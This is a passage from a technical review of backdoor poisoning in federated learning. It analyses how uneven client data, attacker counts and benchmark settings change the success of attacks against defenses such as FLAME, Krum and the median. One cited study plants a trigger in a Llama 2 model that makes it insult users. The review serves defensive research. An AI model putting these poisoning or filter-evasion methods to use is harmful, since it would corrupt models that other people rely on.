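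FedRep also did much worse against ordinary attacks than it had in Qin and colleagues' experiments, where most attacks succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. A fixed patch now succeeded 59.8 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. The number of attackers probably explains much of the gap. A single attacker that joins every tenth round, alongside nine other clients, sends one update in 100, whereas attackers send one in ten when 10 percent of clients are malicious. Private layers may be enough against a lone attacker who only poisons data, which is a realistic threat, but the protection seems to fade quickly as the number of attackers grows.

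PFedBA probably defeats FedRep because its optimized trigger no longer produces a separate cluster of features. If the shared layers give triggered images features similar to those of ordinary T-shirts, an honest client's private layer will label them as T-shirts without having been trained on the trigger. Some of the attack's success may not require planting a backdoor, since the optimized trigger in Dao and colleagues' benchmark already worked on many images before the attack began. A trigger like that is close to an adversarial example, and neither a filter nor a private layer can remove a weakness that honest training creates.

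## Whether uneven data helps or hinders the attacker

Uneven data seems to favor the attacker, since it made most of the filters that Ye and colleagues tested fail. But a test with a filter running can't show whether the attack got stronger or the filter got weaker. Uneven data can affect how easily attackers plant a backdoor, how long it lasts after they stop, and how well the server can identify the attackers. It could help them in one of these ways and hinder them in another.

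Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption*, examined the backdoor attack with no defense at the server. They found that uneven data made it less effective, but that attackers could recover much of the lost effectiveness.

### Weaker and less predictable attacks

Zawad and colleagues controlled unevenness by limiting how many classes a client could hold. Their Heterogeneity Index rescales that limit to a number between 0 and 1:

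$$HI(c) = 1 - \frac{c-1}{C_{\max}-1}$$

Here $c$ is the limit and $C_{\max}$ is the number of classes in the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a limit of ten classes gives an index of 0, five gives 0.56, two gives 0.89 and one gives 1. By the measure from the first section, a client with equal numbers of images from five classes is at a distance of 1.0 from an even mix, about the average for a Dirichlet split at alpha 0.4. The index doesn't depend on how many examples of each class a client holds, and on a dataset with two classes it can only be 0 or 1.

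They used three datasets, one of which, Sent140, is a sample of the Sentiment140 tweets.

| Data | Classes | Training examples | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 62 | 49,644 | 179 | 17 | 2,000 |
| Sent140 | 2 | 6,553 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 200 | 20 | 500 |

The attackers used a distributed backdoor and didn't magnify their updates. In every round, half of the clients were malicious, and each poisoned half of its examples. For each value of the index, Zawad and colleagues ran the experiment ten times and gave the attackers a different mix of classes each time.

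The median attack success rate fell as the heterogeneity index rose, and results varied much more across the ten runs. Dirichlet and Gaussian splits gave consistent results. Zawad and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. A client with few classes learns the features of those classes very strongly, and these can drown out the features of the trigger.

Half the clients in this experiment are malicious, far more than in most other experiments and more than most defenses are meant to handle. The result therefore applies to attackers who start with a lot of influence and lose some of it.

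### The attackers' own data

Much of the variation in attack success seems to come from what data the attackers hold. Zawad and colleagues left the honest clients' data unchanged and tried 25 different class mixes for the attackers, and the success rate varied widely. Adding attackers or poisoned examples didn't reliably raise it.

The attack worked better when the attackers' mix of classes was close to that of the whole training set. In one test, the attack success rate on FEMNIST was 91 percent when the attackers had correct information about the overall mix, 45 percent when they relied on a mix moderately different from the true one, and 24 percent when they relied on a very different one. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 84, 33 and 18 percent.

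This may be another reason the median falls. When every client holds only a few classes, the mix of classes assigned to the attackers is likely to be far from the overall mix. Real attackers control their own data, though, and may be able to match the overall mix more closely. Someone attacking a digit recognizer can easily collect examples of all ten digits, but someone attacking a hospital network would find it harder to get scans of every disease.

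On FEMNIST, attackers who poisoned the same number of examples at different points in their local training had very different success rates, while the choice of rounds made little difference. Well-timed attacks also held up better as data became more uneven, so uneven data appeared protective partly because the standard attack was weak.

### Later tests without a defense

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, report the opposite effect, that uneven data makes undefended attacks more effective. They fine-tuned language models across ten clients, four of them malicious, with all ten taking part in every round. In the test of uneven data, the backdoor made a Llama 2 model respond with insults when the prompt contained a trigger. They write that the average success rate was 61.82 percent at alpha 0.1, but their table of results lists that figure at alpha 0.5 and a lower average at 0.1.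 The table shows success rates in percent under FedAvg.

| Trigger | Alpha 0.1 | Alpha 0.5 | Alpha 10 | Alpha 100 | IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 63.9 | 71.6 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 75.8 |
| Three words together | 86.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 82.0 |
| Any one of three words | 6.3 | 29.3 | 57.6 | 56.1 | 50.0 |
| Phrase naming the year | 41.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 55.1 | 42.0 |
| Phrase naming a topic | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.6 | 90.9 | 81.0 |
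| Average | 55.9 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 72.9 | 66.2 |

The attacks were weakest on the most uneven data, which agrees with Zawad and colleagues, but the evidence is thin. The average is 10.3 points lower at alpha 0.1 than on IID data, and one attack accounts for 8.7 of those points. In that attack, each poisoned example contains one of three trigger words, so each word appears less often in training. The other attacks changed by 12 points or less, and two did slightly better on the uneven data. Alpha 100 and IID are nearly the same split, yet their averages differ by 6.8 points, so the 10.3-point drop could partly be noise.

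Chen and colleagues also created the unevenness in an unusual way, sorting the training texts into five groups by length and varying how much of each group a client received. Two clients with texts of different lengths may still be learning much the same task, so the table provides little evidence about label skew.

The number of attackers had a much larger effect. Without a defense, attacks succeeded on average about 10 percent of the time with one attacker among the ten clients, 16 percent with two, and 38 percent with three. Each additional attacker also brought more poisoned data. Zawad and colleagues found no such pattern, perhaps because differences between the attackers' class mixes hid it.

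*FedLSG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies graph neural networks, which learn from items and the links between them, such as papers that cite one another. The attackers plant a small pattern of extra links as the trigger. The paper creates uneven data with the Louvain method, which divides a graph into closely linked communities, and compares this with an IID split. Of the 20 clients, 60 percent are malicious. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

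| Data | Attack | No defense, uneven | No defense, even | FedLSG, uneven | FedLSG, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | SBA | 47.8 | 48.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pubmed | UGBA | 95.2 | 99.8 | 42.3 | 8.8 |
| Flickr | UGBA | 83.3 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ogb-arxiv | DPGBA | 95.4 | 99.9 | 30.2 | 38.4 |

Without a defense, the attack did better on even data in all four cases, by 0.8 to 6.8 points. Zhou and colleagues explain that when clients hold similar data, poisoned updates influence honest clients more easily. But two of the rates on even data are almost 100 percent, which leaves little room for a difference to show. With 12 of 20 clients malicious, the attack also depends little on how the data is distributed.

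### When honest updates cancel out

In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) argue that uneven data can help attackers who coordinate. Updates from honest clients with different data partly cancel out, while coordinated attackers all push the model in the same direction.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for updates of length 1. If every pair of $n$ updates has cosine similarity $c$, their average has length

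$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}.$$

If nine honest clients send updates of length 1, the average of those updates has length 0.91 when the cosine similarity between each pair is 0.8, but only 0.45 when it is 0.1. A malicious update of fixed size is therefore about twice as large relative to the honest average when the clients' data is more uneven.

When attackers train separately on uneven data, their updates point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged. If four malicious updates each have length 1, their average has length 0.92 when the cosine similarity between each pair is 0.8, and 0.57 when it is 0.1. Lai and colleagues measured the angles between updates on FEMNIST and found that ordinary data poisoning scattered the malicious updates about as much as the honest ones. This could explain why uneven data hurt the attackers in Zawad and colleagues' experiments but might help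 a coordinated group.

Uneven data gave the attacker only a small measured advantage. With 1 percent of clients malicious, the coordinated attack succeeded 83.33 percent of the time when clients held nearly one class each (alpha 0.01), 80.00 percent at alpha 1, and 79.89 percent when clients held nearly identical data (alpha 100). Under MetaFed, one of the three training methods, the effect was slightly reversed. Results for ordinary data poisoning and model replacement changed only modestly across the same range, in tests on tweets with 5,600 clients.

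These tests are closer to a realistic threat than the others because the server chose about 1 percent of clients per round. With 5,600 clients, each round included about 56 clients and, on average, fewer than one attacker. Lai and colleagues also derived a bound on how many attackers are needed, and this bound falls as honest updates spread out. The bound covers the worst case, in which honest updates counteract the attack, so it supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

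Uneven data had a larger effect on which clients the backdoor reached. Lai and colleagues tested each client's model on that client's own data and grouped the honest clients by how badly the attack affected them. On FEMNIST, with a defense based on differential privacy, the attack success rate was 98.5 percent for the worst-affected 1 percent of clients and 31.6 percent for the least-affected half. The gap is partly a result of the grouping, because the score used for it included the attack success rate. But the worst-affected clients also had class mixes most similar to the attackers' data (average similarity 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the least-affected half).

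If the attackers' data resembles that of one kind of hospital, the backdoor might work almost every time at those hospitals and fail elsewhere. The average success rate across clients can therefore be low even when the attack is serious for a few of them.

### How long the backdoor lasts

Dao and colleagues count the rounds above 50 percent, which *Chameleon* (2023), a paper on making backdoors last longer, calls a backdoor's lifespan. Uneven data could lengthen or shorten it. A client with data from only two classes tends to overwrite what the shared model had learned about the others, and it might overwrite the backdoor as well. But honest updates that cancel out move the shared model less, so they might leave the backdoor in place. Fewer clients may also hold the examples that would correct a backdoor on rare inputs.

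The tests don't show whether uneven data helps or hinders the attacker. Lai and colleagues found that the coordinated attack's success rate fell by only about 1 percent over 40 rounds, while model replacement's fell by 40 percent. They compared the two attacks only on uneven data (alpha 0.01), so the result doesn't show whether the backdoor would have faded faster on even data.

Zawad and colleagues tried to help the model forget the backdoor by making each client wait a minimum number of rounds before the server could choose it again. The attack success rate was 87 percent on FEMNIST and 83 percent on CIFAR-10 with a wait of 10 rounds, and 16 and 23 percent with a wait of 20. Their server chose about a tenth of the clients per round, so a wait of more than ten rounds leaves too few clients to fill every round. The success rate dropped between waits of 10 and 20 rounds, so smaller rounds,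 rather than forgetting, may be responsible.

They had clearer success when the server trained each client's model on an IID dataset of its own before averaging. This reduced the attack success rate from 76 to 26 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 96 to 21 percent on FEMNIST. The server's dataset was a tenth the size of the full one, or about 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, whereas FLTrust needs about 100. The results suggest that training on clean, evenly mixed data weakens a backdoor, but they don't show how quickly honest clients with uneven data would weaken one.

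### How well the server can identify attackers

The evidence on detection is more consistent and mostly favors the attacker. Zawad and colleagues compared the last layer of each client's model with the last layer of the previous shared model. As data became more uneven, honest clients' similarity to the shared model fell, and may sometimes have fallen below the attackers'. They attribute this to honest clients overfitting to the few classes in their data.

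*MARS* (2025), which proposes another defense, tested existing ones on CIFAR-10 against 3DFed, an attack that adapts to defenses. FLAME's overall defense score was 86.09 percent at alpha 10 but only around 30 percent at alpha 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, although it had worked down to about 0.4 against the simpler distributed backdoor in Ye and colleagues' tests. FLDetector, however, did worse against 3DFed when data was evenly distributed. *MARS* suggests that 3DFed doesn't need to change its models as much in that case, which makes malicious updates easier to mistake for honest ones. If so, evenly distributed data can make a backdoor both easier to plant and harder to detect.

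FedGraph detected attackers less reliably when data was uneven, although uneven data should help it because, like FoolsGold, it looks for clients who agree too closely. It links clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and identifies attackers by their position in the resulting network. Its true positive rate fell from 98.25 percent at alpha 10 to 85.25 percent at alpha 0.1, where data is more uneven, and its false positive rate rose. Against the trigger phrase that names the year, it caught only 56 percent of the attackers at alpha 0.1, yet the attack still failed completely. That fits the tests without a defense, in which the same attack succeeded only 2 percent of the time with two attackers. A server can safely miss some attackers if those it misses are too few to plant the backdoor.

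Attack success can also change while detection stays about the same. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) tested a reinforcement learning defense on CIFAR-10 and found that attacks succeeded more often on uneven data, even though the defense's ability to rank malicious clients as more suspicious than honest ones hardly changed with alpha. The standard deviation of the attack success rate was 17.32 points at alpha 0.1, compared with 2.87 to 7.78 points at alpha 0.4 and above. With that much variation, a single run on very uneven data can easily mislead.

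### An experiment that would settle it

Most of these studies make the honest clients' data and the attackers' data more uneven at the same time, for example by lowering alpha from 1.0 to 0.1, so their results combine two effects that may oppose each other. The studies also differ in their attacks, models and attacker fractions, which range from 1 to 60 percent.

*Robust Adversarial Defenses in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the effect of uneven data on attacks separately from its effect on defenses. The attacks were untargeted, though, so the findings may not carry over to backdoors.

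A better test would use one attack and one model, and vary the unevenness of honest clients' data and attackers' data separately. Each group's data could be set at alpha 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 or IID, which gives 16 combinations. Every client would have the same number of examples, and every round would include the same number of attackers, so that quantity skew and chance in client selection don't affect the results. Ten runs per combination would make 160 in total.

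Without a defense, the success rate at the end of the attack would measure how well the backdoor was planted, and the backdoor's lifespan would measure how well it persisted. Experimenters would also need to measure how often a model trained without attackers gives the attacker's label to triggered inputs, because models trained on uneven data make more mistakes of every kind. To measure detection, they could run each filter on the recorded updates without excluding any clients, so that its decisions wouldn't affect training.

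The drop in attack strength that Zawad and colleagues found would offer little protection if it occurred only when the attackers' own data became uneven, since attackers can often choose their data. If it occurred only when the honest clients' data became uneven, it would offer real protection, because attackers can't change what honest clients hold. If the attack instead grew stronger as the honest clients' data became uneven, the likely reason would be that honest updates cancel each other out, and a server could test this by measuring how much shorter the average honest update becomes.

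## Why benchmarks rank the same defenses differently

FLAME kept backdoors out of the shared model in Ye and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet alpha of 0.5. Dao and colleagues used the same dataset, alpha and type of network, but found that a backdoor worked on 84.2 percent of triggered images with FLAME, compared with 58.2 percent under FedAvg with no defense.

Alpha describes only the clients' data. Researchers also choose how many attackers join each round, what the attackers send, how long they keep sending it and how far the server moves the model each time. These choices vary between studies and can change which defense looks best.

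### One benchmark, two attacks

The first version of BackFed, from July 2025, covers 14 attacks and 17 defenses. For CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues split the images over 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random each round. They trained the model without attackers for 2,000 rounds, to 74 percent accuracy, and then for 300 more with the defense on, so that the model could adjust to it. The attack then lasted 300 rounds. Whenever the server picked a malicious client, that client put a small fixed patch on 20 of the 64 images in every batch and gave them the target label.

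They also ran a one-round version, in which the attackers scaled up their updates to replace the model. The table shows both attacks. The last column gives accuracy when the model learned from scratch with the defense on and without an attack.

| Rule | Gradual attack: ASR, last 30 rounds | Gradual attack: highest ASR | Rounds above 50% after the attack | One-round attack: ASR | Accuracy, no attack |
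|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 | 70.5 | 263 | 99.4 | 74.8 |
| Median | 59.5 | 90.9 | 6 | 49.8 | 54.1 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 95.9 | 70 | 23.3 | 68.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 94.6 | 20 | 0.8 | 70.8 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 59.4 | 127 | 0.0 | 73.3 |
| RLR | 11.3 | 100.0 | 97 | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 99.6 | 30 | 100.0 | 10.2 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 20.2 | 0 | 75.8 | 68.2 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | – | – | – | 72.6 |
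| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 12.2 | – | – | – | 72.5 |

(The appendix files the accuracies under FEMNIST, but FoolsGold's 10.2 percent is what guessing gives with ten classes, so they almost certainly belong to CIFAR-10.)

Someone who tested only the gradual attack would recommend Krum and reject the trimmed mean, while testing only the one-round attack would lead to the opposite conclusion. Dao and colleagues explain that the median and the trimmed mean can't remove the malicious updates in the gradual attack because they differ too little from honest ones, whereas the magnified updates in the one-round attack stand out.

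They attribute Krum's failure to the magnified updates lying far from the honest ones but close to one another, which draws Krum toward them. This explanation is incomplete. In a ten-client round with $f = 3$, Krum adds up the distances to five neighbors, so two or three magnified updates would still have distant neighbors and score badly, like the tenfold updates in the seven-client example. With $f = 7$, however, Krum would count only the nearest neighbor, and two attackers would be enough to get a magnified update selected. The 75.8 percent may therefore result as much from how Krum was set up as from how it works.

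*Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) tests aggregation rules against attacks on accuracy and reports almost the opposite pattern for Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum. Multi-Krum withstood high-magnitude attacks but failed against stealthy ones and when clients' data differed strongly. Plain averaging did well under mild attacks but collapsed under strong ones. The paper concludes that robustness against one type of attack has limited practical value, since the server's operator can't know in advance which type to expect.

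#### What the scores leave out

RLR is the second-best rule in the table when judged by the last 30 rounds of the gradual attack, but the worst when judged by its highest attack success rate, which reached 100 percent. Models trained from scratch with RLR also learned very little. Ozdayi and colleagues measured accuracy losses of only a few points, partly because they switched the rule on late, so a short test that starts from a finished model can miss most of the lost accuracy.

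Ye and colleagues count a defense as successful if the attack success rate is below 20 percent and accuracy falls by at most 3 points. Multi-Krum is the only defense in the table that meets this standard against the gradual attack. It had an advantage because the server knew exactly how many of the ten updates were malicious in every round and removed that many. The number of clients it flags therefore always equals the number of attackers, which makes its precision and recall equal in every test, at 83.0 percent for the fixed patch.

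Multi-Krum's accuracy without attackers is uninformative in this benchmark, because it removes nobody in that run and should be identical to plain averaging (FedAvg). Its accuracy was still 2.3 points below FedAvg's. That gap must come from chance or some other difference in the setup, so gaps of 2 or 3 points between other defenses in the table may also mean little. The tables list one number per combination and don't report the spread between runs.

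A strong attack can also hide differences between defenses. Against IBA, an attack that trains a small network to generate its trigger, Multi-Krum identified 81.8 percent of the attackers, but the attack success rate was 100 percent, as it was with every other filter. That rate therefore does not distinguish Multi-Krum from a filter that catches no attackers. Optimized triggers work partly without any planted backdoor, so removing most of the attackers may not help.

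The ranking changes again on FEMNIST, where each client is a writer and 30 clients take part in each round. The next table shows the share of attackers that each of three filters caught when the attackers used the fixed patch. The DeepSight filter inspects the submitted models for signs of a backdoor before clustering them.

| Filter | CIFAR-10, alpha 0.5 | FEMNIST, by writer |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5% | 69.4% |
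| DeepSight | 10.4% | 93.7% |
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 83.0% | 26.3% |

These two columns differ in dataset, network, type of unevenness and round size, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible.

### Why FLAME fails in one test and passes in another

FLAME's scores in BackFed are worse than they first appear. The server picks clients at random, so a third of rounds contain no attacker. The other rounds contain about 1.5 attackers on average. FLAME caught 11.5 percent of these attackers, and 4.1 percent of the clients it flagged were malicious. These rates imply that it removed roughly four of the ten clients in each round with an attacker, nearly all of them honest.

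Removing four clients at random would have caught about 40 percent of the attackers. FLAME caught far fewer, so the malicious models must have looked more typical than the honest ones. Removing honest clients also raised the attackers' share of the average from about 15 to 23 percent, which probably explains why FLAME did worse than no defense. Clipping couldn't correct this if the malicious updates were no larger in norm than the median, and the noise was evidently too weak to do so.

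The attacker fraction doesn't explain the disagreement, because Ye and colleagues had far more attackers, which should have led to the opposite result. Other tests of FLAME described in earlier sections don't fit a simple explanation either.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Clients per round | Attackers per round, average | Attack | ASR with FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, alpha 0.5 | 25 | 7.5 | Distributed | Below 20% |
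| Abacha and colleagues, alpha 0.5 | 20 | 4 | Average of three | 1.8% |
| Lyu, Wang and colleagues, uneven amounts of data | 10 | 2 | Highest of several | 18.6% |
| Dao and colleagues, alpha 0.5 | 10 | 1 | Fixed patch | 84.2% |
| Dao and colleagues, alpha 0.5 | 10 | 1 | Distributed | 49.6% |

Across these tests, FLAME does better the more attackers there are. This may be because several attackers with the same goal form a dense group that the clustering can separate from the majority, while a lone attacker gets grouped with the nearest honest clients. The five rows differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

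The number of clients per round might matter too, but it is a weak explanation on its own. FLAME keeps a single cluster of at least $n/2 + 1$ models (six of ten, or 13 of 25), and density is harder to estimate from ten points. But FLAME mostly worked for Lyu, Wang and colleagues, who also had ten clients per round. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), which studied attacks on accuracy, found that the number of clients per round had no noticeable effect, except when attackers manipulated their updates directly and the server used plain averaging.

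The type of attack explains at most part of the gap. With the distributed attack, FLAME caught 35.6 percent of the attackers in BackFed instead of 11.5 percent, and the attack success rate dropped to 49.6 percent, which is still too high to pass Ye and colleagues' test. With FedAvg, the same attack had a success rate of 37.8 percent. Poisoning intensity doesn't explain the gap either, because heavier poisoning usually makes attackers easier to spot, and BackFed's attackers poisoned 31 percent of each batch while Ye and colleagues' attackers poisoned 20 percent of their data.

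The starting model is a better candidate explanation. Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on a CIFAR-10 model with about 92 percent accuracy, whereas BackFed started from one with 74 percent. A weaker model has more to learn, so honest clients with different data probably send larger and more varied updates. *Coward* found that malicious updates were slightly smaller than most honest ones. A smaller update leaves the local model closer to the shared one, near the middle of the group. This would explain FLAME's worse-than-chance detection, though BackFed doesn't measure the effect.

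The tests also differ in length. Nguyen and colleagues measured FLAME's effect on CIFAR-10 in a single late round, when a filter that misses one attacker lets in a faint backdoor. BackFed's attackers had 300 rounds to strengthen a backdoor. Finding out which of these explanations is right would require starting from Ye and colleagues' setup and changing one setting at a time until FLAME failed.

### How a defense can do worse than none

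BackFed's gradual attack had a higher success rate against each of the median, RFA, the trimmed mean, FoolsGold and FLAME than against FedAvg. Three mechanisms could cause this, one of which would be an artifact of the benchmark.

#### The server's learning rate

Dao and colleagues set the server's learning rate $\eta$ to 0.1 for every defense that has one. Their formula for FedAvg includes $\eta$, but the original versions of median, trimmed mean and FoolsGold do not. If those three rules moved the model by their full output each round while FedAvg moved it by a tenth of its output, the differences in the table reflect training speed as well as the aggregation rule.

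A simple model shows the consequences. Let $b_t$ be the strength of the backdoor after $t$ rounds. At full speed, attackers add $p$ per round and honest training removes a share $h$ of what is there:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \eta\,(p - h\,b_t)$$

The learning rate changes how fast the backdoor approaches its ceiling, $p/h$, but not the ceiling itself. With $h = 0.05$ and $\eta = 1$, the backdoor reaches 95 percent of its ceiling in about 60 rounds and loses half its strength 14 rounds after the attack stops. With the same $h$ and $\eta = 0.1$, it reaches 78 percent of the ceiling in 300 rounds and takes 138 rounds to halve. The model also fluctuates more under faster rules, since a round that happens to include two or three attackers moves it ten times as far at $\eta = 1$ as at $\eta = 0.1$.

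The CIFAR-10 results look similar. Under FedAvg and clipping, the highest attack success rate was about 10 to 12 points above the final average, and the backdoor lasted 263 rounds under FedAvg and 127 under clipping. Under the median, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold, the peaks were above 90 percent, but the backdoor lasted only 6 rounds under the median, 20 under the trimmed mean and 30 under FoolsGold. Dao and colleagues varied the rate $\eta$ for FedAvg and likewise found that a larger $\eta$ produced a stronger backdoor that faded sooner. They recommend setting $\eta$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

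It remains a conjecture that the rules ran at different speeds. The FEMNIST results fit it less well, since the backdoor lasted 156 rounds under RFA and 48 under FedAvg. If the conjecture is right, FedAvg at $\eta = 1$ would score well above 58.2 percent on CIFAR-10, and the trimmed mean might no longer look worse than no defense.

#### Removing honest clients and exaggerating small shifts

A filter that removes mostly honest clients increases the attackers' share of those that remain, as FLAME did. The trimmed mean can have the same effect on individual parameters. In the seven-client example, it increased the attackers' contribution to the second parameter from 0.086 to 0.100.

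Another weakness of the median is that it can move further than a plain average when attackers send values close to the honest average. Suppose 16 honest clients send values for a parameter that follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and 4 attackers all send a value one $\sigma$ above the honest average. The plain average moves by $4/20 = 0.20\sigma$. Half of the 20 values lie below the median, and all ten of them are honest, so the median sits where 10 of the 16 honest values fall below it, which is $0.32\sigma$ above the honest average. If the attackers had sent $10\sigma$ instead, the average would have moved by $2\sigma$ and the median still by $0.32\sigma$.

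The median therefore limits large false values and exaggerates small ones, with the crossover at about $1.6\sigma$ in this example. More uneven data increases $\sigma$ and scales everything in proportion, including how large a false value an attacker can send without standing out.

A benchmark's ranking of defenses depends partly on which attacks it includes. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) found plain averaging competitive against ALIE, an attack on accuracy that calculates the average and spread of honest values for each parameter and stays within that range. Plain averaging collapsed under several other attacks. Bulyan, a rule that combines Krum-style selection with trimming, did well on CIFAR-10 against one attack and much worse against several that take distances into account. None of the conventional rules was reliable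 against every attack. A benchmark with many small-shift attacks like ALIE would rank plain averaging fairly high.

### Counting attackers correctly

Many defense papers, including those by Ye et al., Kabir et al. and Abacha et al., use the distributed backdoor attack as their main test. Its reputation comes from experiments in which four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, beat one attacker with the whole trigger. In *SoK*, a systematic review with experiments, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) object that this comparison changes both how the trigger is divided and how many attackers there are.

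One paper reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared attackers who each use part of a trigger with the same attackers using the whole trigger. It then made this comparison in 875 training runs over nine combinations of dataset and network. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate with every random seed in all 30 settings where this was measured, with average increases ranging from 7.5 to 83.4 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions got equal tuning. In a setting with magnified updates, one attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers.

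Splitting the trigger brought no gain in the original compact layout. But when the pieces sat in the four corners of the image, the split trigger beat the complete one on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (a traffic-sign dataset) by up to 18.5 points after 100 rounds of honest training. Lian and colleagues claim these findings only for patch triggers on images.

"Distributed attack at alpha 0.5" doesn't fully specify a test, because the result also depends on how many attackers join each round. In BackFed, attackers joined at random, usually one or two at a time. With the same number of trigger pixels, the distributed attack did worse than the fixed patch, at 37.8 against 58.2 percent under FedAvg. Dao and colleagues found that the distributed attack got stronger when they forced the attackers to join together, as its inventors had done. Ye and colleagues' rounds contained seven or eight attackers on average,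 so the pieces of the trigger usually arrived together. Lian and colleagues argue that an attack's strength depends on the malicious updates that reach the server, not on the fraction of clients that are attackers. Most of the studies they reviewed report only that fraction.

Splitting the trigger also produced several partly working triggers. A single piece reached a median of 86 percent of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19 percent when attackers had trained on the whole trigger. If the full trigger works on 90 percent of images, one piece would work on about 77 percent. Reporting only the full trigger's success rate can hide this, because a defense might stop the full trigger but not its pieces.

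Twelve of the 19 studies don't report how well the backdoor survives a period of training with only honest clients. They measured success rates while attackers were still poisoning the model, so their results can't be compared with measurements of how long a backdoor lasts after the attack stops, like those in BackFed.

### Faulty code and small experiments

Some disagreements come from mistakes in code. Dao and colleagues read the published code of several attacks and found that most add the trigger after normalizing the image (rescaling its pixel values), although a real attacker can only change the image before that step. The code for A3FL, an attack with an optimized trigger, let altered images take values that no real image could have, and the attack became much weaker once Dao and colleagues fixed this. The code for 3DFed calculated distances incorrectly for the DeepSight defense, which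 made DeepSight worse at finding malicious updates.

Neurotoxin, an attack that several recent defense papers test against, drew its poisoned training images and its test images from the same dataset. It also relabeled images from only one class, while other attacks relabel images from every class. In a later version of the benchmark, Dao and colleagues conclude that such bugs inflated the reported performance of several attacks. They add that most attacks need so much computation that a server could exclude them by setting a time limit for clients.

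Results also depend on whether malicious clients share one dataset. Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to make backdoors last, worked better when the clients shared one. Dao and colleagues explain that attackers with different data send updates in different directions and disturb more of the parameters that honest clients use, so honest training erases the backdoor sooner. In a real attack with data at alpha 0.1, the attackers might share a dataset or hold different data, depending on whether they set up their own clients or compromised existing ones.

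A loss of accuracy can come from the aggregation rule instead of the attack. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), a study of anomaly detection for water systems, Krum rejected every poisoned update, but its detection rate was still 9.2 points below the baseline's. The loss was the same under four different attacks because it came from Krum's reliance on a single client's update. Without a "no attack" row in the results table, a reader would attribute the loss to the attacks.

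Experiments with few clients can make different defenses look the same. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) ran its tests with five random seeds, first with four clients and then with six. With four clients, a trimmed mean that removes one value from each end is identical to the median, because both average the two middle values. With six clients and two coordinated attackers, the trimmed mean removed only one attacker, and its prediction error was 84.0, compared with 37.3 for the median and about 21 for Krum. Krum did equally well whether it was set to expect one attacker or two, even though its proof requires at least seven clients for two attackers. The median's error varied by 8.0 between seeds, so a single run could have put it noticeably closer to either the trimmed mean or Krum.

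Long simulation times are one reason researchers run an experiment only once. Dao and colleagues report that their code simulates rounds with 100 clients on CIFAR-10 more than seven times faster than FLPoison, an earlier benchmark that trains the simulated clients one after another. A researcher with the same hardware could use the time saved to run several seeds.

### Thresholds that don't carry over

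A benchmark needs settings for each defense. Dao and colleagues tried to follow the original settings, which is reasonable but tests the settings together with the method. Researchers chose many of those settings knowing which clients were malicious, and using data split evenly or nearly evenly among clients. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnCAgg* that fixed thresholds and fixed numbers of clusters adapt poorly to attackers who change tactics and often discard honest updates when clients hold different data.

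The expected number of attackers, $f$, illustrates the problem. In BackFed's setup, a round contains no attacker 33 percent of the time, one 41 percent, two 20 percent and three or more 6 percent. A real server would have to pick one value for $f$. Always removing two clients would allow for every attacker in 94 percent of rounds, but it would also remove at least one honest client per round on average. With evenly split data this does little harm, because the remaining clients sent nearly the same update.

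Suppose ten of the 90 honest clients have unusual data and Multi-Krum scores them as more suspicious than an attacker, as it did in the seven-client example. A server that assumes one attacker ($f = 1$) removes one client per round. With evenly split data, it would catch the attacker in every round that has exactly one. With these ten clients, about two thirds of those rounds also include at least one of them, and the server removes an honest client instead of the attacker. The number of removals still matches what the server expects. Raising $f$ catches more attackers, but only in rounds where the server also removes every client with unusual data. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals* makes a related criticism of DnC, another filter, which needs the number of malicious clients or a reliable upper bound on it.

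Clipping can increase an attacker's influence even when it excludes no clients. On evenly split data, honest updates might have norms between 1.8 and 2.2, so a bound of 2.5 would not affect them. On an uneven split, nine honest clients might send updates with norms of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 5 and 6, while an attacker sends one with norm 2.5. Clipping then raises the attacker's share of the total length of all updates from 8 to 11 percent, because the server shortens five honest updates and leaves the attacker's unchanged. A looser bound avoids this but lets the attacker send a larger update, so neither bound suits both splits.

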